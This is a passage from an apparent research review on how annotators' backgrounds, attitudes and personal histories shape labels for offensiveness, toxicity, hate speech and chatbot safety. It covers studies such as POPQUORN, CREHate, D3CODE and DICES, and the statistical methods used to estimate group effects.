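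| Graduate degree, compared with high school | +0.05 (not significant) | −0.14 | +0.06 |

Black annotators rated the comments about 0.29 of a point more offensive than white annotators did, similar to the gap of 0.26 on the anti-Black posts in Sap's study. They also rated the emails more polite, so they were not harsher judges overall. Education had no clear effect on offensiveness ratings, but people with degrees rated the emails less polite than people without degrees did. The researchers suggest that people with higher social status may expect more deference.

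Group differences on the reading task are more surprising because the questions have correct answers. The score measures how closely the highlighted words match the official answer. Annotators usually found the right place but often highlighted too many words, so some of the differences may come from how people highlight rather than how well they read. The researchers also checked 50 imperfect matches and found eight in which the annotators were right and the official answer was wrong.

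The significance tests probably make the POPQUORN results look more certain than they are. The statistical model adjusts for differences between items, but it treats 50 ratings from one person like ratings from 50 people. The 262 people who rated offensiveness fall into ten age bands of about 25 each, so a few unusually strict people can shift the result for a whole band. This may be why the results for age are erratic. People aged 60 to 64 gave much higher ratings than the youngest group, but those in their late fifties gave almost the same ratings as the youngest, and those over 65 were in between.

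Pei and Jurgens also averaged the ratings of each racial group and compared them with the comments' original offensiveness scores. The correlation was 0.66 for white annotators and about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators. They infer from this that the original annotators were probably white. But the gap could arise even if the groups held the same views, because an average of several ratings is much less noisy than a single rating. Each comment had about nine ratings. In a sample that mirrors the US population, perhaps five or six of these came from white annotators and one from a Black annotator. Agreement on this task was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.29), so a single rating from an annotator of any race would probably correlate with the original scores at only about 0.4.

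The evidence on gender is inconsistent. Sap's group found that women rated anti-Black posts as more offensive than men did, but found no significant gender difference for swearing or African American English. In POPQUORN, men and women rated the comments almost identically. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research on Wikipedia comments in which women gave lower toxicity ratings than men. A requester therefore can't assume that adding more women will shift the labels in a particular direction.

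Gender differences also appear in judgements unrelated to offence. Developers of artificial voices ask listeners to rate the quality of recordings from 1 to 5, then average the ratings. *MOS-Bias* (Ren, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 39,000 such ratings and found that men gave an average of 2.99 and women 2.89. The gap was 0.17 points for the worst recordings and 0.03 for the best, perhaps because ratings near the top of the scale have little room to differ.

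The probability of a gap this large arising by chance was far below one in a trillion, but with so many ratings, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. The gap is small, with a Cohen's d of about 0.09, less than a third of the gender difference on Sap's anti-Black posts. The speaker's gender mattered slightly more than the listener's, since both men and women rated female voices about 0.14 points higher than male ones.

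In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the US to judge the same 350 chatbot conversations. This avoided a common weakness of such comparisons, in which different groups label different items or only a few people label each one. The conversations make up DICES-350, the part of the dataset with the most balanced design, and in each one someone had tried to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe answer. The researchers removed 19 annotators for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Of the 104 who remained, 25 were white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial.

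Each annotator answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. If an annotator answered "yes" to any question, their overall judgement of the conversation was "unsafe". About 60% of the 36,400 overall judgements were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and the rest were "unsure".

Aroyo and colleagues report group differences mainly in how much annotators agreed with others of the same race. Latino annotators agreed with each other most on a measure that corrects for chance, but on two measures of how concentrated the answers were, white annotators agreed most and multiracial annotators least. These results don't show that any group was stricter, because two groups can call the same share of conversations unsafe while one is much more divided about which ones. The researchers conclude that some demographic characteristics influence safety judgements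 more than others, but give no effect sizes for differences in the ratings themselves.

### Country and culture

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) compared hate speech labels from five countries where English is an official or main language. For each of the 1,580 posts in the dataset, CREHate, five people in each country decided whether the post was hateful, with 1,061 people taking part in total. The majority vote in each country became that country's label. All five countries had the same label for only 56.2% of the posts.

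Some disagreements seem to depend on local knowledge. One post was a racist joke about trees in Harlem, a historically Black neighbourhood of New York. Most annotators in each of four countries labelled it hateful, but most in South Africa didn't, possibly because the joke makes sense only to someone who knows who lives in Harlem. Local readers can also be more lenient. A post from Singapore called Malays self-righteous. Most annotators in Australia and Britain considered it hateful, but most in Singapore did not.

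Any two groups of five people will disagree about some posts, even if everyone comes from the same country. To allow for this, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew random groups of five from all 25 annotators of each post and compared the groups' majority labels.

| Groups compared | Posts with the same majority label |
|---|---|
| Australia and Britain | 83.7% |
| Two random groups, on average | 81% |
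| Two countries, on average | 78.8% |
| Singapore and South Africa | 74.0% |

Random groups disagreed on 19% of the posts, and groups from different countries disagreed on about 21%. Lee and colleagues emphasise that the average agreement between countries is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the random average. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. It amounts to that many standard deviations because the random averages, which each covered 1,580 posts, varied very little. For most pairs of countries, choosing different individuals would change the labels nearly as much as choosing a different country. The gap is larger for Singapore and South Africa, whose agreement is seven percentage points below the random average.

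This study recruited annotators through different platforms depending on their country. The Singaporean annotators, whose labels differed most from the rest, were the only ones recruited through Tictag. The Americans came from Mechanical Turk and everyone else from Prolific. Platform can't be the whole explanation, because British and American annotators agreed with each other more than random groups did despite using different platforms. Still, some of the difference in the Singaporean labels may be due to who works on Tictag rather than to nationality.

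Lee and colleagues also grouped the same annotators by other characteristics, and found that labels differed significantly by race, gender and education but not by the rest. They report p-values, which measure how surprising a difference would be if the groups were actually the same, not how large the difference is.

Two of the researchers then read 400 of the posts on which countries disagreed to find out why. The most common reason was sarcasm, followed by personal bias on divisive topics. The two researchers did not always choose the same reason, and their agreement before discussing their answers was 0.56 on Cohen's kappa, a version of kappa for two annotators.

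For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 40 English comments on a scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Each of the 4,554 comments received at least three ratings from each region. The researchers also sorted the annotators into six clusters based on their answers to 36 questions about moral values, such as fairness, loyalty and respect for authority.

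This let the researchers compare geography with values. They divided the agreement within each group by the agreement between its members and everyone else. A ratio of 1 means people agree with their own group no more than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe. It was 1.00 for the region that includes China. The region that includes India had a ratio of 1.04, which was not significantly above 1.

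Results for moral values were less consistent. One cluster had the highest ratio of all, 1.46, but four of the others were close to 1. In the remaining cluster, whose members agreed least with the moral statements overall, the ratio was 0.75, so they agreed with each other less than with outsiders. Sorting people by general values did not, then, reliably produce groups that label alike. The attitudes that mattered most in Sap's study were much more closely related to the subject of the posts.

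Even the high ratios come from very low agreement. In sub-Saharan Africa, agreement beyond chance was 0.14 within the region and 0.10 with people elsewhere, so two people from the region agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. The choice of comments made low agreement more likely, because the researchers drew half of them mainly from comments that had divided earlier annotators and chose another 40% because they mentioned a gender, sexual orientation or religion.

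The regional splits are also hard to describe as liberal versus conservative. For one comment that blamed feminism for transgender athletes and students, the majority chose "offensive" in the Arab region, Latin America, North America and Oceania, but "not offensive" in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa and the regions around India and China. Some of these majorities may have depended on one vote, because there were as few as three people per region.

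Davani and colleagues also found that people in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose "I do not understand this message" for about 6% of comments, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the region around China. The comments were in English, so one would expect the opposite if the answers measured only comprehension. People may differ in how willing they are to admit not understanding something. Women chose the option more often than men, and people over 50 more often than younger people. Requesters who discard these answers, as Davani and colleagues did for the rest of their analysis, lose slightly more judgements from some groups than from others.

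### Lived experience as expertise

Some researchers treat belonging to an affected group as a form of expertise. If they are right, some differences between groups arise because one group knows something the other does not. Goyal and colleagues describe an early example, a 2016 study in which Zeerak Waseem compared feminist and anti-racist activists with annotators recruited without any selection. The unselected annotators were more likely than the activists to label tweets as racist or sexist.

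Waseem treated the activists' labels as correct, so the comparison could not reveal the activists' mistakes. Goyal and colleagues also cite later work in which a classifier trained on expert labels flagged tweets as sexist nearly twice as often when they used language associated with Black users rather than white users. The experts' knowledge of sexism and racism apparently did not prevent a different kind of bias.

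Community knowledge is easier to defend as expertise when annotators must judge what a writer meant. *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) compared graduate students with experts based in Chicago. According to the conference abstract, the two groups labelled 1,851 tweets with images for a project to detect aggression and loss among young people involved in gangs. In related work, Frey, Patton and colleagues hired young people who had once been in gangs to explain the context of posts (*Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, 2020).

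Patton and colleagues found that the students and the Chicago experts disagreed, and concluded that this kind of annotation needs people who know the community. Disagreement alone doesn't show who was right. But someone who knows the people and places involved is more likely to recognize what the writer of a post meant, such as whether they were mourning a friend or threatening revenge. There may be no comparable fact about whether a post is offensive.

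Goyal's team tested whether ordinary crowdworkers from an affected group would label differently from others. They set up three pools of annotators in the US, all aged 18 to 35. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the control pool was neither. Each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments five times. The researchers had picked two thirds of the comments because they mentioned one of the two groups. The table shows the odds that the control pool gave a comment a higher rating, relative to each of the other pools. A value below 1 means the control pool was less likely to see the problem.

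| Type of problem | Relative to African American pool | Relative to LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.99 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| Attack on identity | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Insult | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Profanity | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Threat | 0.71 | 0.82 |

Most of these differences are very small. If the LGBTQ pool rated 20% of comments as toxic, an odds ratio of 0.96 would mean the control pool rated about 19% as toxic. The largest difference is for threats, which are rare. If the African American pool saw a threat in 2% of comments, the control pool would see one in about 1.4%. The African American and control pools did not differ significantly on overall toxicity.

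Two pools of annotators can give similar ratings on average and still disagree about individual comments, because differences in opposite directions largely cancel out. The average toxicity ratings of the African American and control pools differed by at least one point on a four-point scale for 12.4% of comments, and the figure for the LGBTQ pool was almost the same. Of the comments with large differences, 71% mentioned an identity group, compared with about 49% of those with no difference. Some of these differences would appear between any two groups of five people, and D3CODE also found that comments about identity divide people generally. The 12.4% is therefore an upper limit on how often belonging to the pool changed a comment's average rating by a point or more.

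Where the pools disagreed strongly, annotators from outside the group more often saw toxicity. The control pool rated 7.2% of these comments as toxic, and the African American pool rated 4.5% as toxic. This resembles Waseem's finding and goes against the assumption that members of a targeted group will always be more easily offended. Group members may be better at recognising friendly or reclaimed uses of a word.

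The recruitment process may have reduced the differences between the pools, because it taught everyone the same general idea of toxicity first. Candidates answered 50 screening questions, saw an explanation for each wrong answer and needed at least 75% to continue. The researchers left out ambiguous questions about the two identity groups to avoid teaching people the "right" answer on the comments they wanted to study. Munir and colleagues gave no such test and also found no significant difference in harm ratings between people with and without direct experience of a topic, but their sample was much smaller.

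Professional expertise can produce larger gaps. In DICES-350, safety specialists also labelled the 350 chatbot conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority label for 34% of them. In nearly all these cases, the specialists judged the conversation unsafe and the crowd judged it safe. The specialists write the safety guidelines for such systems, so they may have noticed risks that the crowd missed, or they may have applied a stricter rule.

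### What the samples leave out

Nearly all the text in these studies is in English. Davani and colleagues accepted only people who reported reading and writing English very well, and in many of their 21 countries such people are probably better educated than average. People there who don't speak English may differ more from Americans than these annotators did. Most of the tasks also involve judging whether language is offensive, hateful or unsafe. The few others, such as rating politeness or voices, are not enough to show how background affects other kinds of annotation.

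Annotators reported their own identities, usually by choosing from a short list. Such lists fit some countries better than others. D3CODE has no data on caste, although it covers the region around India. It also has none on sexual orientation, although many of its comments mention the subject. Its quotas covered only men and women, because the researchers judged it unsafe to collect data on non-binary gender in many of the countries.

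None of the studies used a random sample of the population. Even POPQUORN, which matches the US in age, sex and race, includes only people who had signed up to Prolific and chosen the task. Sap and colleagues varied the title of their recruitment survey, sometimes emphasising free speech and sometimes hate speech, and encouraged conservatives and people of colour to take part. That helped them find a politically diverse group, but it may also have attracted people with strong views on the subjects the study measured, which would make the correlations larger than they are among ordinary annotators.

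## How much of the disagreement does background explain?

The gaps between groups in the previous section are differences between averages. People in the same group also disagree, so these gaps don't show how much of the disagreement between annotators comes from their backgrounds. Researchers estimate this by splitting each label into parts and comparing how much each part varies.

### Splitting a label into parts

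Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, write each label as the sum of three terms. (They are a different team from the one behind the election study.)

label = item baseline + group shift + personal remainder

The label is 1 if the annotator calls the item offensive and 0 if not. The item baseline is the share of a broad pool of annotators who would call it offensive. The group shift is how far the share among people with this annotator's demographic profile differs from the baseline. The personal remainder is everything else, such as the annotator's own taste and experience, a misreading or a careless click.

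Suppose half of the annotators belong to group A and half to group B, and 45% of A and 55% of B call a comment offensive. The baseline is 0.50, and the shift is −0.05 for A and +0.05 for B. If a member of B answers "not offensive", which is coded as 0, the remainder is −0.55, because 0 = 0.50 + 0.05 − 0.55. This remainder is eleven times the size of the group's shift.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The share of variance that group membership explains is the variance of the group shifts divided by the variance of the labels. Half of the labels here are 1 and half are 0, so each is 0.5 from the mean and their variance is 0.25. Each shift is 0.05 from their mean of zero, so the variance of the shifts is 0.0025. Group membership therefore explains 1% of the variance, and the other 99% is disagreement within the groups.

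Yet the two majorities disagree, so a requester who recruited only from A would probably publish "not offensive" as the gold label, while one who recruited only from B would probably publish "offensive". The majorities differ because opinion on the comment is almost evenly divided. If 20% of A and 30% of B called a comment offensive, group would explain slightly more of the variance (1.3%), but both majorities would answer "not offensive". The share of variance alone therefore doesn't show how often the choice of annotators changes a gold label.

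Explaining 1% of the variance also sounds less useful for prediction than it is, because variance is calculated from squared differences. Someone who knows each annotator's group can guess their answer to the first comment correctly 55% of the time, compared with 50% without knowing the group.

### How large is the share?

Wang and colleagues estimated how much of the disagreement demographic characteristics explain in D3CODE, DICES and POPQUORN, three datasets from the previous section. They looked only at variation among people who had labelled the same item, considered one characteristic at a time, and corrected for chance differences. No characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in DICES.

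If two groups were the same size and annotators were evenly split on whether an item was offensive, a share of 6.2% would mean that about 38% of one group and 62% of the other found it offensive. That gap is large enough to matter to a requester, but it hardly helps predict whether two particular people will agree. In the same datasets, two annotators chose the same label 63% to 71% of the time, and belonging to the same group raised this by at most 3.1 percentage points.

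Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, fitted a regression to each of ten datasets, using all the recorded annotator characteristics together and a separate baseline for every text. The characteristics explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance. The table shows five of the results.

| Judgement | Recorded characteristics | Explained by annotator | Explained by text | Unexplained |
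|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness (POPQUORN) | demographics | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
| Politeness (POPQUORN) | demographics | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |
| Toxicity (Sap and colleagues) | demographics, attitudes | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% |
| Toxicity (Kumar and colleagues) | demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
| Irony (annotators in five countries) | demographics | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% |

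These percentages are shares of all the variance, including the differences between texts, so they are not directly comparable with Wang's. The texts in Sap's data differ a lot in how toxic they are, which makes the annotators' share look small. Leaving out the differences between texts raises that share from 4.5% to about 10%, and raises the share for offensiveness in POPQUORN from 2.9% to about 4%.

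For comparison, Hu and Collier ran a similar regression on how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. Demographics, attitudes and behaviour together explained 72% of the variance. They suggest that political polarisation makes votes easier to predict, while judging a tweet leaves more room for personal interpretation.

Besides personal opinion, the unexplained part of the disagreement includes the effects of beliefs and experiences that nobody recorded, and annotators' own inconsistency. Hu and Collier's regression adds up the effects of separate characteristics, so if being older matters only for conservatives, or only for posts with swearwords, the regression will miss much of that effect.

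### Why small shifts show up in averages

Members of a group share its shift, but their personal remainders differ in direction, so the remainders tend to cancel out when averaged. If the remainders are independent and each has variance σ², the average of n of them has variance σ²/n. Averaging over more members of the group does not reduce the shift.

In the example, σ² within each group is 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.25. The next table shows how this variance affects a requester who recruits n people from group A, where 45% of members find the comment offensive.

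| People from group A | Typical random error in the percentage | Chance that their majority answers "not offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 55% |
| 5 | 22 points | 59% |
| 25 | 10 points | 69% |
| 101 | 5 points | 84% |
| 1,001 | 1.6 points | over 99% |

With five people from each group, the majority view in both samples matches that of their groups only 35% of the time. In another 17% of cases, both are reversed, so most of A's five call the comment offensive and most of B's five do not. CREHate, the five-country dataset in the previous section, had five annotators per country for each post, so it could not reliably show a difference of this size on a single post.

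Wang and colleagues argue that this cancelling explains why researchers disagree about the value of demographic information. They had language models predict each annotator's label, first from the text alone and then from the text and the annotator's demographic profile. They then averaged the predictions within each group and across everyone who had labelled the item. Nine models worked from instructions alone, and four received further training on the task. The table shows the results for the version in which models also reasoned about how the profile might matter.

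| What the model predicted | Instructed, text only | Instructed, with profile | Trained, text only | Trained, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual labels (F1, higher is better) | 0.410 | 0.426 | 0.357 | 0.351 |
| Group averages (squared error, lower is better) | 0.263 | 0.235 | 0.198 | 0.181 |
| Average of all annotators (squared error, lower is better) | 0.191 | 0.128 | 0.120 | 0.075 |

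Profiles made little difference to the predictions for individuals but clearly improved the predictions of averages. The improvement for groups fits the argument about cancelling. The even larger improvement for the average of all annotators must come from better estimates of the baseline, because the group shifts add up to roughly zero across the whole pool, so knowing them can't improve that prediction.

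Part of it may also come from how the researchers calculated the averages. The trained models always gave their most likely answer, so a model that saw only the text gave the same "yes" or "no" for every annotator of an item. Its average was 0 or 1, even if 40% of the annotators had found the item offensive. A model that also saw profiles gives a mix of answers, so its average will often be closer to 40%, even if it matches the answers to the wrong people. On F1, which here compares only the majority answers, profiles raised the trained models' score for all annotators only from 0.412 to 0.421.

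When the models estimated the baseline directly, as a percentage, profiles helped mainly by making them less likely to predict that nearly everyone would agree. From the text alone, the models predicted that fewer than 10% of people would be offended for 37% of the items. With profiles and reasoning, this share fell to 26%, and the true figure was 17%. The profiles may have helped more by indicating that annotators differ than by showing how particular groups differ.

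### Many labels from one person

The σ²/n rule assumes that the remainders are independent, which is reasonable when n different people label one item. It fails when researchers pool a dataset in which each person labelled many items, as Pei and Jurgens did with POPQUORN, because an unusually strict annotator's remainders tend to be positive.

Statisticians deal with this by adding a random intercept for each annotator, which divides the personal remainder in two:

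label = item baseline + group shift + annotator's usual strictness + what is left

The model gives each annotator a random intercept, which represents how strict that person is compared with their group's average. It assumes that these differences follow a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the data. A gap between groups counts as reliable only if it is large compared with the differences between individuals. The random intercept makes the estimate of the gap's uncertainty more realistic without absorbing the gap itself.

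Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) show in *Who and What?* how much this matters for POPQUORN. They repeated Pei and Jurgens's analysis of offensiveness, first with a random intercept for each comment only, as in the original, and then with one for each annotator as well. The standard error in the table is the typical error in the estimated gap.

| Comparison | Gap, without and with annotator intercepts | Standard error, without and with | p-value, without and with |
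|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Asian annotators | 0.18, 0.19 | 0.04, 0.16 | 0.00004, 0.24 |
| White and Asian annotators | −0.11, −0.10 | 0.04, 0.13 | 0.005, 0.46 |
| Aged 25–29 and over 65 | −0.30, −0.30 | 0.04, 0.16 | below 0.0001, 0.06 |
| Aged 60–64 and over 65 | 0.20, 0.19 | 0.05, 0.18 | 0.0001, 0.29 |

The gaps hardly changed, but the standard errors became about 3.5 times as large, and none of the gaps remained significant. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent labels, the 13,036 ratings contain about as much information on group differences as one rating from each of 1,000 people.

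This also gives a rough measure of how much annotators differ in strictness. If each person gives m labels, and any two of their remainders correlate at ρ, the variance of a group average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what independent labels would give. POPQUORN's annotators each gave about 50 ratings, so the larger standard errors imply a ρ of about 0.24. Strictness would then account for about a quarter of the variation that the text and the recorded characteristics leave unexplained, far more than the 2.6% or less that Wang's team found for any demographic characteristic.

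The gaps may still exist even though they are no longer statistically significant. Allowing for the usual margin of error, Black annotators could rate comments anywhere from 0.13 points lower to 0.50 points higher than Asian annotators. A study would need almost three times as many people for an estimated gap of 0.19 points to reach significance.

The table also compares each racial group only with Asian annotators, who were few. The gap between Black and white annotators is still about 0.29 after the correction. The published figures suggest a standard error of about 0.11 for this gap, so it would probably be significant in a direct test.

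### Differences that depend on the text

A characteristic has a main effect if it raises or lowers people's average rating across all texts. It interacts with the text if its effect differs between kinds of text. If women rate insults aimed at women higher than men do, but rate other swearing lower by the same amount, gender may have no main effect and still affect the ratings of many comments. In the three-part equation, the group shift would be positive for some items and negative for others.

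Maurer and colleagues looked for both kinds of effect in four datasets. Besides the annotators' recorded characteristics, they measured features of each text, such as the number of hateful words, and included random intercepts for annotators and texts. This gave them hundreds of possible effects to test, 455 for POPQUORN alone. To avoid mistaking chance patterns for real effects, they used a method that pulls weak or uncertain effects strongly towards zero, and kept an effect only if its 90% interval excluded zero.

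In POPQUORN, seven effects survived: five of text features and two interactions between a text feature and an annotator characteristic. None was a main effect of an annotator characteristic. In the interactions, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators', and men and women responded differently to comments that named particular people.

Maurer and colleagues found similar results in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which annotators rated social media comments on a three-point scale. Fifteen effects survived, and again none was a main effect of an annotator characteristic. In one interaction, between age and politics, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. Another interaction, between being Hindu and text with slang, misspellings or non-Latin characters, was probably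 an accident, because more Hindu annotators happened to receive such comments and they tended to rate them as not hateful.

A method this cautious will miss some real effects, especially with only 262 people in POPQUORN. The fact that main effects did not survive is therefore weaker evidence than the interactions that did, though the Hindu example shows that interactions can also mislead.

Attitudes were more prominent in the other two datasets. D3CODE has over 4,000 annotators, so Maurer and colleagues randomly split them into two halves and analyzed each. The only annotator characteristic with a main effect in both halves was how strongly people valued care, meaning protecting others from physical and emotional harm. Around 40% of the surviving effects were interactions between annotators' characteristics and particular kinds of words. For example, women may have rated comments containing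 slurs about prostitution higher than men did.

Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both halves of the annotator pool, even though the two halves had similar demographics and judged the same comments under the same instructions. For example, the interaction between living in Egypt and abusive words survived only in the first half. A requester who recruits a second panel with the same demographic quotas should therefore expect some of the patterns to change.

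The researchers analysed three separate samples from the fourth dataset, Kumar and colleagues' collection of toxicity ratings. The only annotator characteristics with main effects in all three were whether the annotator was personally fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. These questions are very close to asking whether the comment is toxic, so the answers predict the label well, as a second rating of the comment would. They reveal little about why one person objects and another doesn't.

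### From groups to individuals

Statisticians call it the ecological fallacy to assume that a person thinks as their group does on average. In the example with groups A and B, it would mean assuming that every member of B finds the comment offensive, although 45% don't. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) warn that people may misread research on annotator groups in this way, and test whether group membership helps to predict individual labels.

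They trained a model on 111,780 toxicity labels by 5,002 people from Kumar's data, with a separate output for each annotator. A second version added a layer for each demographic group, shared by its members. The added layers make the model larger, which could improve its predictions for reasons unrelated to demographics. To control for this, they trained a third version with people assigned to groups at random, keeping each group's size unchanged. The scores below are F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over toxic and non-toxic labels.

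| Annotators | No groups | Real groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |
| Bachelor's degree | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.8 |

None of the differences between versions was significant. For the youngest annotators, real groups seemed to help by a point, but random groups helped just as much.

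However, the model had already learned from about 17 labels by each person. If women are slightly stricter on average, a particular woman's labels already reflect that, so knowing her gender adds little. The experiment shows that group membership is largely redundant when a model has someone's earlier labels, but not whether it helps with a person who has never labelled anything.

To test how much of the disagreement background explains, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, combined five US datasets on offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, safety and sentiment, with 147,297 labels by 2,614 people. They trained a language model to predict individual labels from the text alone, the text plus the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or the text plus an ID number for the annotator.

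When the model was tested on new texts labelled by annotators in the training data, demographics improved its predictions, but each annotator's identification number improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the number alone. For annotators not in the training data, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

If the model had learned how groups differ, demographics should also have helped it with new annotators. The researchers suspected that it was instead using demographics to recognise individuals. In the offensiveness data, 17 annotators were white women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was a Black man in his sixties with a college degree, so his profile identifies him. When the researchers compared annotators with unique and common profiles, they found that demographics helped mainly with the unique ones and gave no consistent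 gain for the common ones.

They also suggest that people with rare profiles may have had more distinctive experiences that shape their judgements. This would explain the gain for unique profiles, but not the failure with new annotators. A shortage of annotators to learn from seems unlikely to explain the results, since the pattern was the same with 183 annotators in the offensiveness training data and 1,036 in the sentiment data. Because the group shifts that Wang's team measured were so small, one would expect little improvement for individuals.

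### Attitudes, demographics and personal histories

In Sap's study, racist beliefs predicted ratings of anti-Black posts much better than race did. Evidence from other datasets is mixed on whether attitudes explain more than demographics. Kumar's data, which include attitudes and behaviour, had the largest explained share in Hu and Collier's comparison, at 10.6%. But the share was 9.7% for a dataset on social acceptability and 9.1% for the irony data, which both include only demographics. It was only 3.6% for a sentiment dataset that includes attitudes. Annotators judged different things in each dataset, so comparing the shares can't show what attitudes add.

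Maurer's results are mixed too. Valuing care had an effect in D3CODE, but none of the attitude questions in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus had a surviving main effect. Attitudes may be most useful when they concern the subject of the labels. Orlikowski and colleagues cite research on sexism by Jiang and colleagues (2024) in which attitudes related to the task mattered more than demographics.

*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) compares demographics and attitudes with other things that people reveal about themselves. The researchers used a Reddit forum where users describe a personal conflict and others vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. They treated the voters as annotators and searched each voter's other comments on the forum for personal disclosures. To help a model predict a person's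 vote, they gave it up to five of that person's comments containing one kind of disclosure, choosing those most similar to the conflict.

| Information about the voter | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 56.0 |
| Demographics | 67.4% | 58.6 |
| Attitudes | 66.1% | 57.4 |
| Experiences | 66.7% | 56.1 |
| Relationships | 67.8% | 56.0 |
| Five random comments | 67.1% | 58.1 |
| Five comments most similar to the conflict | 71.4% | 62.6 |

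Demographics predicted votes better than attitudes did on both measures, but hardly better than five comments chosen at random. About 70% of all votes were that the writer was not in the wrong, so a model that always gave this answer would have been about 70% accurate. Only the model given the five most similar comments did better. What someone wrote about a similar conflict was more useful for predicting their votes than any single category of information about them.

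The comparison is less clear than the category names suggest, because the researchers found the statements by searching for set phrases. "Demographics" included "I'm an omnivore", and "attitudes" included anything beginning with "I think", even a comment on someone else's plan. When the researchers checked 100 comments in each category by hand, 17 under attitudes and 9 under demographics were not clear statements about the writer. Attitudes might have done better if the researchers could have asked people about them directly.

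### Which results really conflict?

*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) appears to contradict Orlikowski's 2023 experiment, which used toxicity data from the same source. Zhang and Çöltekin combined all the recorded characteristics, including income, political ideology and the importance of religion. Their model also learned to place annotators who gave the same labels closer together. Its F1 score for individual toxicity labels was 0.645, compared with 0.543 for a model that had a separate output for each annotator and no demographic information. They argue that Orlikowski's model had too few labels per person to learn from, and that single characteristics are too crude.

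Both criticisms are reasonable, but these results don't show that the model learned how groups differ. Zhang and Çöltekin kept the test texts out of the training data, but not the test annotators. Their figures imply that about two thirds of the annotators in the toxicity test had also labelled training texts. In a second dataset, on hate speech, nearly all the test annotators had. A profile with seven or more characteristics will often belong to only one person, so the model could have been recognising individuals, as Orlikowski's model did in 2025.

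The size of the improvement also depends on which component converts the text into numbers. With the component used for the main results, a text-only model scored 0.415 on hate speech and the proposed model scored 0.725. With RoBERTa, the scores were 0.702 and 0.710. For toxicity, a gain of about 0.03 remained with RoBERTa, so the extra characteristics may have some value there. Testing on new annotators would show whether that gain comes from group patterns.

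Wang's results do not conflict with either of Orlikowski's studies, because predicting a group's average is a different task from predicting one person's label. A requester needs group averages to know whether a new panel would produce different gold labels, but an annotator's earlier labels are a better guide to how that annotator will label the next comment.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) found the reverse of Orlikowski and colleagues' ranking. Demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while annotators' identification numbers made them worse than predictions from the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues discuss this result and suggest that the dataset or the model's design may explain the difference, but they leave this for others to test.

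## When annotators disagree, whose labels should count?

Nothing that researchers record about annotators explains most of their disagreement. Some of the rest comes from views the annotators really hold, and some from haste, misreading or opinions they made up because the form required an answer. A requester would like to keep the real views and drop the mistakes, but when only one annotator labels an item "offensive", the requester can't tell from the label alone which it is.

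### Telling a view from a mistake

Asking the same person to label an item again helps show how much disagreement comes from inconsistency rather than different opinions. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, cites research in which people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Two people with identical views would disagree about as often. On Leonardelli's tweets, pairs of annotators disagreed 29% of the time. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but annotators can clearly disagree about an item without holding different opinions.

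Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply decades of survey research to the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots. They sort answers into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. A constructed preference is an opinion formed on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. A measurement artifact comes from a confusing task or a misused scale. Only a genuine preference reflects the person's own values or tastes.

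To tell these apart, researchers check whether each annotator is consistent. They can show someone the same item twice, reword it, change the order of the options, or compare the person's answers on related items. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, one person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words. The same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 17% of cases.

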